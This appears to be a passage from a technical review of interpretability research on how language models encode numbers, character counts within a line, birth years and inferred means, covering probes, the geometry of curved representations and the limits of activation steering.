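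On average, numerical distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. Replacing the logarithmic distance with the plain difference reduced the combined figure to 57%. Writing the numbers in the prompt as int(911), which marks a number in programming, lowered the share explained by edit distance alone to 16%, while writing them as str(911), which marks a string, raised it to 31%.

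This logarithmic distance equals 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger, apart from a tiny correction for zero. The distances from 1 to 10 and from 10 to 100 are both 0.9, so on a straight line the distance from 1 to 100 would be 1.8 instead of 0.99. The measure levels off in the same way as the exponential kernel in the co-occurrence theory, which produces a curve. But any rating between 0 and 1 has to level off somewhere, so the ratings can't show whether the activations lie on a curve.

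Marjieh and colleagues also fitted linear probes to Llama-3.1-8B to predict the distance between the two numbers in the prompt. The numerical probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with numerical distance, and the string probe's had a correlation of 0.65 with edit distance. Each probe's predictions also correlated with the other measure, at 0.39 and 0.53. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because numbers of different lengths are far apart by both measures.

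The mixture can affect decisions. In one test question, the target concentration of a compound was 785 parts per million, and the options were 685 and 791. Llama-3.1-8B chose the number that shared more digits with the target instead of the closer one in 37% of such cases, while GPT-4o did so in only 0.02%.

A probe could recover a number's magnitude perfectly even if the model encoded only the number's spelling, much as a probe can recover latitude from separate country directions. If each position in a three-digit number had ten perpendicular directions, one for each digit, the probe could assign 200 to a first digit of 2 and 300 to a first digit of 3, assign values to the tens and units digits in the same way, and add the three values.

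As with the left-out countries, a probe fitted without any number in the 700s would fail on 731 if the model used such a code. Random splits, like the one Levy and Geva used, can't reveal the code because they leave every digit in the fitting data.

### One direction or several

The evidence for a single direction is strongest for approximate size. In Llama-2-7B, one principal component explains 60% of the variance in the activations and orders the numbers almost perfectly. Such a compressed line would fit the log-odds theories if the model's uncertainty were a bell curve of fixed width on a logarithmic scale. Adding a magnitude direction to the activations also tends to increase the model's answer, as expected if the model uses that direction.

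Exact values need more dimensions. The circles for a three-digit number take up six dimensions, and the poor transfer between notations suggests that different ways of writing the same value use further directions. Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* that linear models could recover numbers from embeddings with an R² of at least 0.95, while principal components explained less than 40% of the embeddings' variance. They describe the remaining variance as noise, but some of it may be structure unrelated to size, such as spelling.

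Models most plausibly have an approximate, compressed code for magnitude and more precise codes for digits. Levy and Geva suggest why models would keep the digits as well. A 1% error in a code for value turns 120 into 121, but a 1% error in the code for each digit is too small to change any digit.

A digit code is to be expected in Llama-2 and Mistral 7B, because they tokenise numbers one digit at a time. Llama 3 has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, yet Levy and Geva found digit circles there too, so the tokeniser can't have forced the model to represent those digits separately.

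Tokenisation may also explain why the size order was so weak in Llama-3.1-8B (0.41) when AlQuabeh and colleagues tested it, although Cacioli found clear compression in Llama-3-8B. All but one of Cacioli's numbers were single tokens in Llama 3. AlQuabeh and colleagues included longer numbers, which Llama 3 splits into groups of up to three digits, so 1,000 and 100,000 both take two tokens. Token count therefore does not rise steadily with a number's logarithm in Llama 3, whereas it does in Llama-2. The two studies also took activations from different positions, one at the number itself and the other at the equals sign after it, just before the model writes the number's first token.

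## Character counts within a line

To continue a text with a fixed line width, such as an old email or a court ruling, a model needs the number of characters on the line so far. Unlike years and numerals, this count does not appear in the text as tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) keeps the count and uses it to determine when to start a new line.

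### A count that is never the next token

In the main example, lines can hold up to 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 with the space before it, so the model has to predict a newline. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because the line would reach only 46.

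To decide whether the next word fits on the current line, the model has to count the characters already on the line, infer the line width from earlier lines, subtract the count from the width, and compare the result with the word's length. Its input is a list of token numbers, which doesn't include the length of each token.

No pair of tokens contrasts a count of 42 with a count of 43, because the model outputs only a word or a newline. If the width is 50 and the next word is "aluminum", the word fits at a count of 20 and at a count of 30, so the log-odds of a newline against "aluminum" give little reason to distinguish the two counts. The distinction matters in documents with other line widths, such as 25 or 35 characters.

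Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku usually put newlines in the right places by the third line.

### Ten features along one curve

A linear probe after the second layer recovers the character count with an R² of 0.985. If all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, the typical error would be about 5 characters, longer than a short word like "tin". Gurnee and colleagues started with such probes and made little progress. They understood the mechanism only after examining the features of a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers at once.

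Ten of its features respond to the character count. Each feature's activation rises and falls smoothly over one stretch of the line, and the stretches overlap so that most counts activate two features. At the word "called" in the example, one active feature covers counts of about 35 to 55 and the other about 45 to 65. The stretches get wider further along the line, so the features represent large counts less precisely than small ones. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings.

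They also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, without using the features. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance among the averages. The averages lie in order along a twisting curve, which looks like a helix in the first three components. When they rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, the result followed the same curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

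The curve also has ripples. Averages for neighbouring counts point in similar directions, those for counts further apart point in partly opposite directions, and at still greater distances the similarity becomes positive again. Co-occurrence theory derives such ripples from word statistics, but a character count has no corresponding word whose neighbours could be counted. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the ripples to fitting many distinguishable values into few dimensions. In a simulation, they placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, made each point attract its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repel the rest, and got a rippled curve.

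### Why the count isn't a straight line

A curve can space neighbouring counts as far apart as a straight line of the same length, while fitting into much less room. This helps because large activations are a problem for a transformer, whose layers rescale each activation to a standard size before processing it.

Suppose neighbouring counts must be 1 unit apart. On a straight line centred on zero, the 150 counts extend to about 75 units on each side. On a circle, they fit within a radius of 24. With two more pairs of dimensions, we can add waves that go round two and three times while the first goes round once, and write

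v(θ) = r (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ),

where each character adds 2.4 degrees to θ. All 150 counts now lie about 11 units from the centre. A straight line confined to the same distance would have to put neighbouring counts only 0.15 units apart, so noise would blur them far more easily.

On this six-dimensional curve, counts 10 apart have a cosine similarity of 0.63, compared with 0.91 on the circle. This greater separation comes with ripples in the similarity, which falls to −0.44 for counts 31 apart, returns to zero at 50 apart and drops to −0.33 at 75. Using one perpendicular direction per count would avoid the ripples but would take 150 dimensions.

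Gurnee and colleagues give a second reason, which concerns how the model compares the count with the width. It does this in an attention head, which lets one token draw information from earlier ones. The head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, and gives more weight to tokens whose keys have a large dot product with the query. If the count and the width were each represented by a single number, the dot product would be proportional to their product. For a width of 50, it would keep rising as the count passed 40, 50 and 60, with no distinct change at 50 to mark the edge of the line.

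In the photograph example, the contexts could lie on a straight line because the softmax compared the logits of different years. The logit of 1910 also kept rising as the context moved to later years, but the logits of later years rose faster and exceeded it. A document with one fixed width has no other widths to compare, so the match between count and width can peak only if the counts lie on a curve.

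### Turning one curve against another

The activation at each newline encodes the width of the line that just ended, on a curve of its own. In the activations, the directions for a character count and an equal line width are only slightly similar, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. The query and key matrices of one attention head, which Gurnee and colleagues call a boundary head, align each count almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. This head attends strongly to the previous newline when the current line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

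In the first wave of the six-dimensional curve above, a width of 50 is at 120 degrees and a count of 42 is at 100.8 degrees. Suppose the head moves every count forward by 8 characters by rotating the first wave by 19.2 degrees, the second by 38.4 and the third by 57.6. The count of 42 then coincides with the width of 50. The same rotation aligns a count of 72 with a width of 80, so one fixed matrix works for every width.

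The extra waves make this detector more precise. At a count of 30, which is 12 characters too early, the similarity is 0.88 with the first wave alone and 0.49 with all three. The head can use a single matrix to slide a curve along itself if the curve is built from such waves, but not if the curve is arbitrary. Haiku's curve is close to this form, since waves explain at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components.

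The first boundary head that Gurnee and colleagues describe gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so it isn't enough on its own to tell these distances apart. Other heads in the layer rotate the character-count curve by different amounts, and their outputs change most at other distances from the edge. Each head's output varies almost entirely along one line, but the sum of these outputs traces a two-dimensional curve on which the remaining distances are evenly spaced. About a third of the way through the model, this sum activates features that signal an approaching edge.

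These features don't yet depend on the next word. About 90% of the way through its layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Both representations are only moderately curved over the range from 1 to 15. In the example, 8 characters remain, while "aluminum" needs 9 with its space and "tin" needs 4. Because the two quantities lie in separate directions, a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

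Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary, derived from average activations, on real text. It scores a position where a newline should follow higher than one where it shouldn't 91% of the time. The errors come partly from Haiku's mistakes in predicting the next word.

The log-odds theories fit this last step best. The choice between a newline and "aluminum" is binary, and by then the evidence for it varies roughly along a straight direction. The theories do not describe the curves from which the earlier layers compute that evidence.

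### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Haiku uses the count curve by deleting the curve's subspace from the activations at an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline.

The researchers then changed the character count in the "aluminum" example. They subtracted the average activation for 42 characters, added the average for another count, and adjusted the preceding token to match. Changing the activation only within the six dimensions altered whether the model predicted a newline. The same kind of swap worked for the number of characters remaining.

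The swap's success is good evidence that the model uses the subspace, but it doesn't establish that the model needs the whole curve. The swap moves all six coordinates to their usual values for the new count, so it would succeed even if later layers read only one of them. Changing the activation only along the linear probe's direction would be a useful comparison. The boundary heads provide stronger evidence for the curve, because their matrices align the counts and widths across the whole range.

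Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict an error, which would be hard to do from a probe score. The heads that attend to the previous newline sometimes attend instead to "@@", a marker in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the line's length drew the heads' attention and disrupted the newline prediction. Of 180 two-character sequences, most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately, and the few that disrupted the prediction mostly came from code. The more attention a sequence drew away from the previous newline, the more it tended to change the prediction.

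### Real pieces and pieces made by the tool

Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the averages as two descriptions of the same object, although the features look like a piecewise code and the averages look like a curved one. The strengths of the two or three active features locate a point on the curve, and that point determines which features are active.

The descriptions would conflict if "piecewise" meant that each stretch of counts had a direction unrelated to the others, like the separate country directions in the objection to maps. Ten unrelated directions would need about ten dimensions, and neighbouring directions would be no more similar than distant ones. Haiku represents the count in about six dimensions, and the similarities between its feature directions show the same ripples as the averages. The representation is therefore a curve that can also be described in pieces.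 It is unclear whether the borders between the pieces affect what the model does.

The separate features may come from the tool, since a sparse autoencoder divides even a perfect circle among many directions, as Engels and colleagues found. If it can use only one direction at a time for points on a circle of radius 1, the largest error is 0.31 with ten evenly spaced directions and 0.16 with 20. A larger autoencoder could therefore keep reducing its error by dividing the same circle into smaller pieces. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, warn that autoencoders may do this instead of learning rarer features.

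In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data made by mixing known smooth shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices. They varied how many features the autoencoder could use at once. When it could use about four, a compact group of features spanned each shape. When it could use more, many redundant features covered overlapping parts of each shape. The shapes stayed the same, so the difference came from the number of features allowed.

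They then trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Concepts such as colour and temperature formed smooth shapes in a few principal components, but the autoencoders needed far more features than the shapes had dimensions. Each feature reconstructed a local patch, and together the patches approximated the shape with straight segments. The features differed considerably between autoencoders, but their combined reconstructions placed points on a shape in closely matching positions. This suggests that the shape is a property of the model and that its division into features depends largely on the autoencoder.

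Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence against this for character counts. In crosscoders of three sizes, the features covered very similar ranges of counts, with the same gradual widening, and the larger crosscoders did not simply divide the curve more finely. They suggest that the start of the line fixes where the ranges fall, since no count can be below it. But all three were crosscoders, so the similarity could still come from how crosscoders divide any curve of this shape. Gurnee and colleagues also found some splitting, with three features covering roughly the same counts: one for lines of any width, one mainly for wide lines and one mainly near the edge.

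Training the same crosscoder on an artificial smooth curve with Haiku's shape and noise could help settle the question. If ten widening features appeared there too, finding them in Haiku would not be evidence of borders in the model. It could also help to vary the type of tool and the number of features it can use at once, since a real border should stay at the same character count.

The rebuilt curve has kinks, while the averages it departs from are smoother, which suggests that the tool adds some of the division. However, averaging over many texts can itself smooth out steps. With typical errors of 5 characters, it could hide steps a few characters wide, but probably not steps of 20.

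A more direct test would be to change the model's count one character at a time and look for plateaus in the response of later layers, like those between weekdays. If the borders are real, the response should change fastest at the same counts whatever the line width. The count swaps could be used for this test, but they would have to cover many texts and widths.

Some pieces are real in a different sense, because they correspond to parts of the network. In Haiku's first layer, several attention heads each estimate a different part of the count. One attends to the previous newline for about the first four tokens of a line and contributes to the directions for 5 to 20 characters. After that, it contributes to the directions for about 40 characters, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the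 model adds the outputs together. Disabling a head should therefore damage particular counts, whatever tool the researcher uses to describe them.

Features can also reveal structure that a smooth curve would not produce. Most of the autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues trained had features for the last digit of a year, each active once every ten years. Cutting a smooth timeline into stretches wouldn't create a feature that is active for 1903, 1913 and 1923. Such a feature more likely reflects a digit code like the one for written numbers.

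### Other models and longer lines

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights aren't public, so other researchers can't repeat the full analysis on it. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, looked for the same curve in Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe worked best at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86, and the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 again formed a helix-like curve. Removing the three dimensions that contain the curve sharply increased the error in placing line breaks, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect.

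They also trained a small addition to the model to bring these activations closer to an ideal helix, without training it on where to break lines. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Copying the resulting helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so most of the improvement came from changes outside the helix. Training the model directly on line breaks reduced the error to 4.6, while bringing the activations only slightly closer to the helix. These results give only weak support to the idea that the helix shape itself improves line breaking.

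*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports a related mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. When the model writes a sentence of a set length, the mechanism compares the current position with the target length, using the same geometric pattern as line breaking in Haiku. The mechanism also operates in various other tasks, some of which never state the target. The pattern is therefore not unique to one model or to line breaks. But all these tasks involve counting towards a limit, so the results don't show that models handle dates or latitudes in the same way.

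The range of counts is also narrow. Gurnee and colleagues studied lines of up to 150 characters, which cover most fixed-width text. Todd and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on lines of up to 300 characters and found that it placed line breaks less accurately at larger widths. They suggest that the geometry is most distorted for values that are rare in training text, but they describe the helix only for counts up to 150. Beyond that, the curve might flatten, or the model might count less accurately, which would blur the averages even if the underlying curve continued.

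## Changing a quantity inside the model: birth years and predicted means

Researchers can find the limits of a code by pushing an activation further and further along it and recording the model's answers. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) did this with facts such as Karl Popper's birth year, and found that pushing along a single direction made the stated year later and later. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) pushed a model's estimate of an average along a straight line and got a distorted prediction. These results are compatible because the experiments recorded different outputs, even though the first seems to favour a straight-line code and the second a curved one.

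### Finding a direction for birth years

Heinzerling and Inui studied birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude in Llama 2 7B and 13B, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B. For each property, they asked the model about 1,000 well-known people or places and saved the activation at the last token of the name, from a layer about 30% of the way through the model. They used the model's own answers as labels instead of the true values.

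They then applied partial least squares, which finds directions one at a time, choosing each by how strongly positions along it vary with the answer. For birth years in Llama 2 13B, seven directions gave an R² of 0.91, four reached 95% of that, and the first alone gave about 0.5. A prediction from seven directions is still one weighted sum of the activation's entries, and therefore a single direction, so these results don't prove that the model represents birth years in several dimensions. The first direction may do poorly because it also picks up other things that vary with birth year, such as a person's profession.

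Heinzerling and Inui adapted their definition of a "monotonic representation" from Jiang and colleagues' binary definition. It requires the differences between activations to be multiples of one vector, with larger values further along that vector. The definition allows a straight-line or a compressed code, but not a curved one. Activations for real names can't satisfy it, because two people differ in much more than their birth years. The experiment tests the weaker claim that adding more of one vector keeps moving the answer in the same direction.

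### Moving Karl Popper's birth year

To test this, they added multiples of each direction to the activations in five neighbouring layers, at up to four tokens around the end of the name. The multiples covered the range of positions they had measured for real names, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The table gives some of Llama 2 13B's answers for Popper, who was born in 1902.

| Strength | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 5 |
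|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1902 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1902 | 1882 |
| −0.1 | 1887 | 1902 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1902 | 1929 |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1930 | 1957 |
| 0.6 | 1932 | 1955 | 1968 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 1955 | 2012 |
| Rank correlation | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Along direction 5, the answers never move the wrong way, but the strongest push forwards adds 110 years while the strongest push backwards subtracts only 22. A straight line fitted to the answers at all 21 strengths in the paper has an R² of 0.85. The rank correlation is higher, at 0.98, but it would be the same if the last answers had been 3012 instead of 2012, because it depends only on their order. Showing that an effect is monotone is therefore a much weaker result than showing that it is linear, which would require equal pushes to add equal numbers of years.

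The other directions work less well. Moving backwards along direction 2 has no effect. Along direction 1, the answer falls to 1619, returns to 1888 and falls again to 1815.

Predictions overshoot badly when the edited quantity is a population. Without any edit, Llama 2 13B puts the population of the German town of Zittau at 40,000. The first small push upwards, with a strength of 0.1, raises this to 10 million. With stronger pushes, the answer stays at 1.3 billion for several steps and ends at 7.5 billion. The strongest push downwards only reduces it to 12,000. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model jumps to numerals that are common in its training text, such as the populations of China and of the Earth. They also mention the way the model splits numbers into tokens as a possible cause.

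Heinzerling and Inui take the jumps and plateaus as a sign that the effect of this direction isn't linear, but a perfectly linear effect on the log-odds would also produce jumps. Llama 2 writes years one digit at a time. Suppose that, after "19", the log-odds of "0" against "2" start at 3 and fall by 1 with every step. The answer stays in the 1900s for three steps and then jumps to the 1920s, even though every step changes the log-odds by the same amount. Heinzerling and Inui recorded only the model's answers, so we can't tell from their data whether the model's internal code jumped or the odds changed gradually.

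### Decoding, steering and side effects

A property's probe score also poorly predicted how well steering would work. The table compares probe scores with steering correlations for Llama 2 13B. The correlations are averaged over 100 people or places that were not used to fit the directions.

| Property | R² of the probe | Directions needed for 95% of that R² | Rank correlation between push and answer |
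|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 4 | 0.84 |
| Population | 0.79 | 4 | 0.65 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 6 | 0.55 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 2 | 0.88 |

Elevation is the hardest of these properties to decode but the easiest to steer. This may be because steering only requires a direction that roughly corresponds to "more", whereas decoding requires the right height for each town. Longitude may steer badly because it jumps from 180 to −180 degrees.

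The side effects support a general direction for "more". Pushing along a birth-year direction also changed the death year the model gave, with a rank correlation of 0.68. This is partly expected, since someone born fifty years later would also have died later. But side effects were common across the properties. In Llama 2 7B, the correlation averaged 0.65 for the targeted property and 0.53 for the others. In the 13B model, the averages were 0.85 and 0.58, though 0.85 is hard to reconcile with the low correlations for longitude and population in the table. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model uses one shared scale from small to large, which the context turns into years or metres, and that the larger model adds scales for particular properties.

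*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) extends the method to questions that compare two entities, such as which of two people was born first. In Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, changing one person's activation within the birth-year subspace can flip the answer. This is further evidence that the models use the subspace. But the answer depends only on the order of the two years, so the result can't show spacing or curvature.

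### Inferring a mean from a list of numbers

A birth year appears in the output only when someone asks for it, whereas Sarfati and colleagues studied a quantity that affects the odds of every next token. They gave Llama-3.2-1B, which has one token for each whole number from 0 to 999, long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, such as "533,460,689,432,". After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the bell curve, so its output showed the mean and spread it had inferred.

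Of the cases so far, this is the fairest test of log-odds theory because the next token expresses the quantity, no number is split into digits, and the researchers could steer at the last layer, where the softmax identity applies.

They collected activations at the commas, where the model predicts the next number. At layer 14 of 16, the activations for means from 300 to 700 (with σ = 100) lay along a smooth curve in the largest principal components. The activations for standard deviations from 20 to 200 (with μ = 500) lay along another curve, roughly perpendicular to the first. Other models in the Llama, LFM and OLMo families showed similar curves.

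Sarfati and colleagues also fitted a linear probe that sorts activations into nine classes, one for each mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. Its accuracy rose from 0.87 in the first layer to 0.99 in the last. The probe vectors for the classes changed smoothly with the mean. A probe that separated 300 from 350 worked only on nearby pairs.

These probe results are weak evidence of curvature. Even if the activations lay on a straight line, a probe with its cut-off at 325 would put both 400 and 450 in the higher class and be right only half the time. Poor transfer therefore indicates a curve only if the cut-off is adjusted for each pair. The probe vectors can also form a curve when the activations don't, just as the year tokens lay on a parabola while the contexts lay on a line. Sarfati and colleagues caution that the arrangement of the probes doesn't describe where the activations lie.

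### The shape that softmax predicts

In the softmax derivation, contexts that predict bell curves of fixed width lie on a straight line. If the width varies too, their coordinates are

f = (μ/σ², 1/σ²).

With the mean held at 500, the first coordinate is always 500 times the second, so changing the spread also moves f along a straight line. The steps are very uneven, and going from σ = 20 to σ = 50 covers 85% of the distance to σ = 200. Across all combinations of mean and spread, f traces out part of a flat plane. This seems to conflict with both curves in Llama.

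However, the prediction covers only the part of the final activation that affects the odds between numbers, while the plots show the whole activation one layer earlier. Llama also rescales every final activation to a standard size before computing the logits, which turns a line into an arc. One coordinate can still move in equal steps along the arc. For example, if the vector has length 1, one coordinate can go from 0 to 0.4 to 0.8 while the length of the rest shrinks from 1 to 0.92 to 0.6.

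Sarfati and colleagues also tried to locate activations for new combinations of mean and spread by adding the shift for the mean to the shift for the spread. The results missed the real activations, as the derivation predicts, because the first softmax coordinate, μ/σ², isn't a sum of one term for the mean and one for the spread. For example, starting from μ = 500 and σ = 100, adding the shift to μ = 700 and the shift to σ = 50 gives a first coordinate of 0.07 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.22 and a second of 0.0004. Their ratio is the mean, which comes out as 550 instead of 700.

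### Straight and curved routes from 300 to 700

In the steering experiment, Sarfati and colleagues took last-layer activations from lists with a mean of 300 and added half the average difference between activations for lists with means of 700 and 300. If the contexts lay on the predicted line, the output would be a bell curve around 500 with the same spread of 100. The mean reached 500, but the distribution was much wider.

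When they instead followed a smooth curve through the average activations for 300, 350, 400 and so on, the output stayed close to a bell curve with σ = 100. This result is less informative than the failure of the straight route, because the curve passes through the average activation for 500, which ought to produce a normal prediction for 500 anyway. Only the stretches between the averages test the curve, and each is just half a standard deviation long.

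The widening can be traced further because only the rescaling and the softmax follow the last layer. The logits halfway along the straight route must therefore be close to a weighted average of the logits for 300 and 700, multiplied by a factor from the rescaling. That factor is at least 1, because the midpoint between two vectors is never longer than their average length, and a factor above 1 narrows the distribution. So if both original outputs had been exact bell curves with σ = 100, the steered output's σ could not have exceeded 100.

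The original outputs most likely have heavier tails than a bell curve. Suppose 99% of the probability follows the bell curve and the other 1% is spread evenly from 0 to 999. The distribution around 300 then has a standard deviation of about 105, which looks like a good match, but averaging the logits for 300 and 700 gives a standard deviation of about 194. The average depends on the probability that each distribution assigns near the other's centre, four standard deviations away. There, the evenly spread 1% contributes many times more probability than the bell curve does.

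*Density estimation with LLMs* (2024) gives some reason to expect such departures. It finds that in this kind of task, the predictions of LLaMA-2 and other models stay close to those of kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on each number seen so far and adds the bumps up. Sarfati and colleagues found that Llama-3.2's predictions are smoother than the sample, which is consistent with a bias toward bell curves, but this smoothness doesn't guarantee that the far tails are exact.

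The curved geometry therefore contradicts the straight line that an exact bell curve implies, but not the underlying softmax identity. As with the ages in Llama 3.1 8B, a straight line was unlikely to hold over such a long range. A direct check would compare the steered output with the average of the two original sets of logits. Steering over 100 years instead of 400 would also help, because the extra tail probability matters much less over the shorter range.

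Sarfati and colleagues say the straight route leaves the model's normal activations, but the model also produces wide distributions without steering. When they switched a list from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after 1,000 numbers, the predicted mean moved quickly, while the spread first grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The steered activations might resemble this uncertain state, although the steering experiment did not compare the two.

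The two experiments don't conflict, because a straight push across a curved code can still have a monotone effect on the answer. Along the straight route, the predicted mean rose as intended and only the spread was wrong. Heinzerling and Inui recorded a single year for each push, so they would not have noticed if the distribution had widened.

### When stronger pushes stop working

Several recent papers examine how far steering can go, mostly with traits such as joy or power-seeking. The most relevant to log-odds theory is by Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. Their steering vector is the difference between the average activations for texts with and without a trait. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability in the first group minus that in the second. At the final layer, a push of strength α multiplies the probability of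 each token by

exp(α M(z)),

after which the softmax rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A token gains probability as long as its M(z) is above the current average of M, weighted by probability. The average rises with α, so nearly every token first gains and then loses. Only the tokens with the highest M(z) keep gaining.

A token probability that rises and then falls is a nuisance when the model is being steered toward a trait, because words such as "joyful" can fade while a few other tokens take over. For a scalar quantity, this pattern is expected, since the probability of 1910 has to rise and then fall as the model's estimate moves from 1900 to 1950. The theorem assumes that each token has only two possible probabilities, one in contexts of its own concept and one elsewhere, but the argument about rising averages needs only the softmax.

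Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that strengthening an already strong steering vector has little further effect at any layer of a transformer, because the model rescales its activations. Suppose an activation has length 10 and we add a perpendicular steering vector of length 10. After rescaling to length 1, the coordinate along the steering vector is 0.71. Making the steering vector ten times as long raises this only to 0.995. Eventually the output depends only on the steering vector and not on the prompt. Across eleven models and twelve traits and topics, the prediction error did level off at large strengths.

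Such a plateau would appear even if the code were perfectly linear and unbounded. It probably doesn't explain the model's answer that Zittau has 7.5 billion inhabitants, because Heinzerling and Inui kept their pushes within the range of real activations. If the plateau did explain it, the strongest push should produce the same answer for every other town.

The usable range of steering strengths for a trait can be narrow. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) measure strength in units of the distance between the average activations with and without the trait. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the effect of a power-seeking vector flattened at about −0.6, peaked at about 0.5 and then declined. They therefore find the best interval for each vector and rescale it to run from −1 to 1.

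They also propose setting an activation's position along the vector to a chosen value instead of adding a fixed amount. This would suit measured quantities, since adding "20 years" to every name leaves people born in different years at different positions. But power-seeking has no unit or correct value. The decline after 0.5 could mean that the code ends there, or that stronger pushes damage the activation in other ways.

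*The Shape of Beliefs* describes a steering method that works over only part of a quantity's range. Besides following the average activations, Sarfati and colleagues steered the model along the probe vectors for successive means. This kept the spread near 100 only while the mean rose from 300 to about 500. The model produces normal predictions for a mean of 700 when it reads suitable numbers, so the limit near 500 comes from the steering method, not from how the model encodes the mean.

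A straight push may also stop working because the activation space is curved. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on activations for four traits and divided the length of the shortest path along the learned surface by the straight-line distance. The ratio was often well above 1, which they take as evidence against a flat space. The ratio is hard to interpret because their method measures the two lengths in different spaces and deliberately lengthens paths through regions with little data. A decoder that doubled all lengths would give a ratio of 2 even for a flat surface, unless a further step corrected for scale.

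Their steering results are easier to interpret. On artificial spheres whose curvature they controlled, steering along a curved path worked better than steering along a straight one mainly when the curvature was high. The curved path also worked better for most of the traits they tested in two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) provides a simpler test for curvature, which is to measure whether the differences between paired activations point in similar directions. Across 36 datasets about a model's behaviour and personality, steering was more reliable when they did. The same measure would work well for a scalar quantity. The steps from 300 to 350 and from 650 to 700 point the same way on a straight line, but the first and last steps on a half circle point in nearly opposite directions, so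 one steering vector can't work at both ends.

A direction can also affect the output only for certain kinds of content. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), swapping a one-dimensional subspace between prompts of the form "In [year], there" changes the tense of the continuation. When the replacement comes from a prompt such as "In Amsterdam, there", the swap gives the intended result 0% of the time in most layers and at most 46% in the others. Every activation has a position along that direction, but the position controls tense only when it comes from something like a year.
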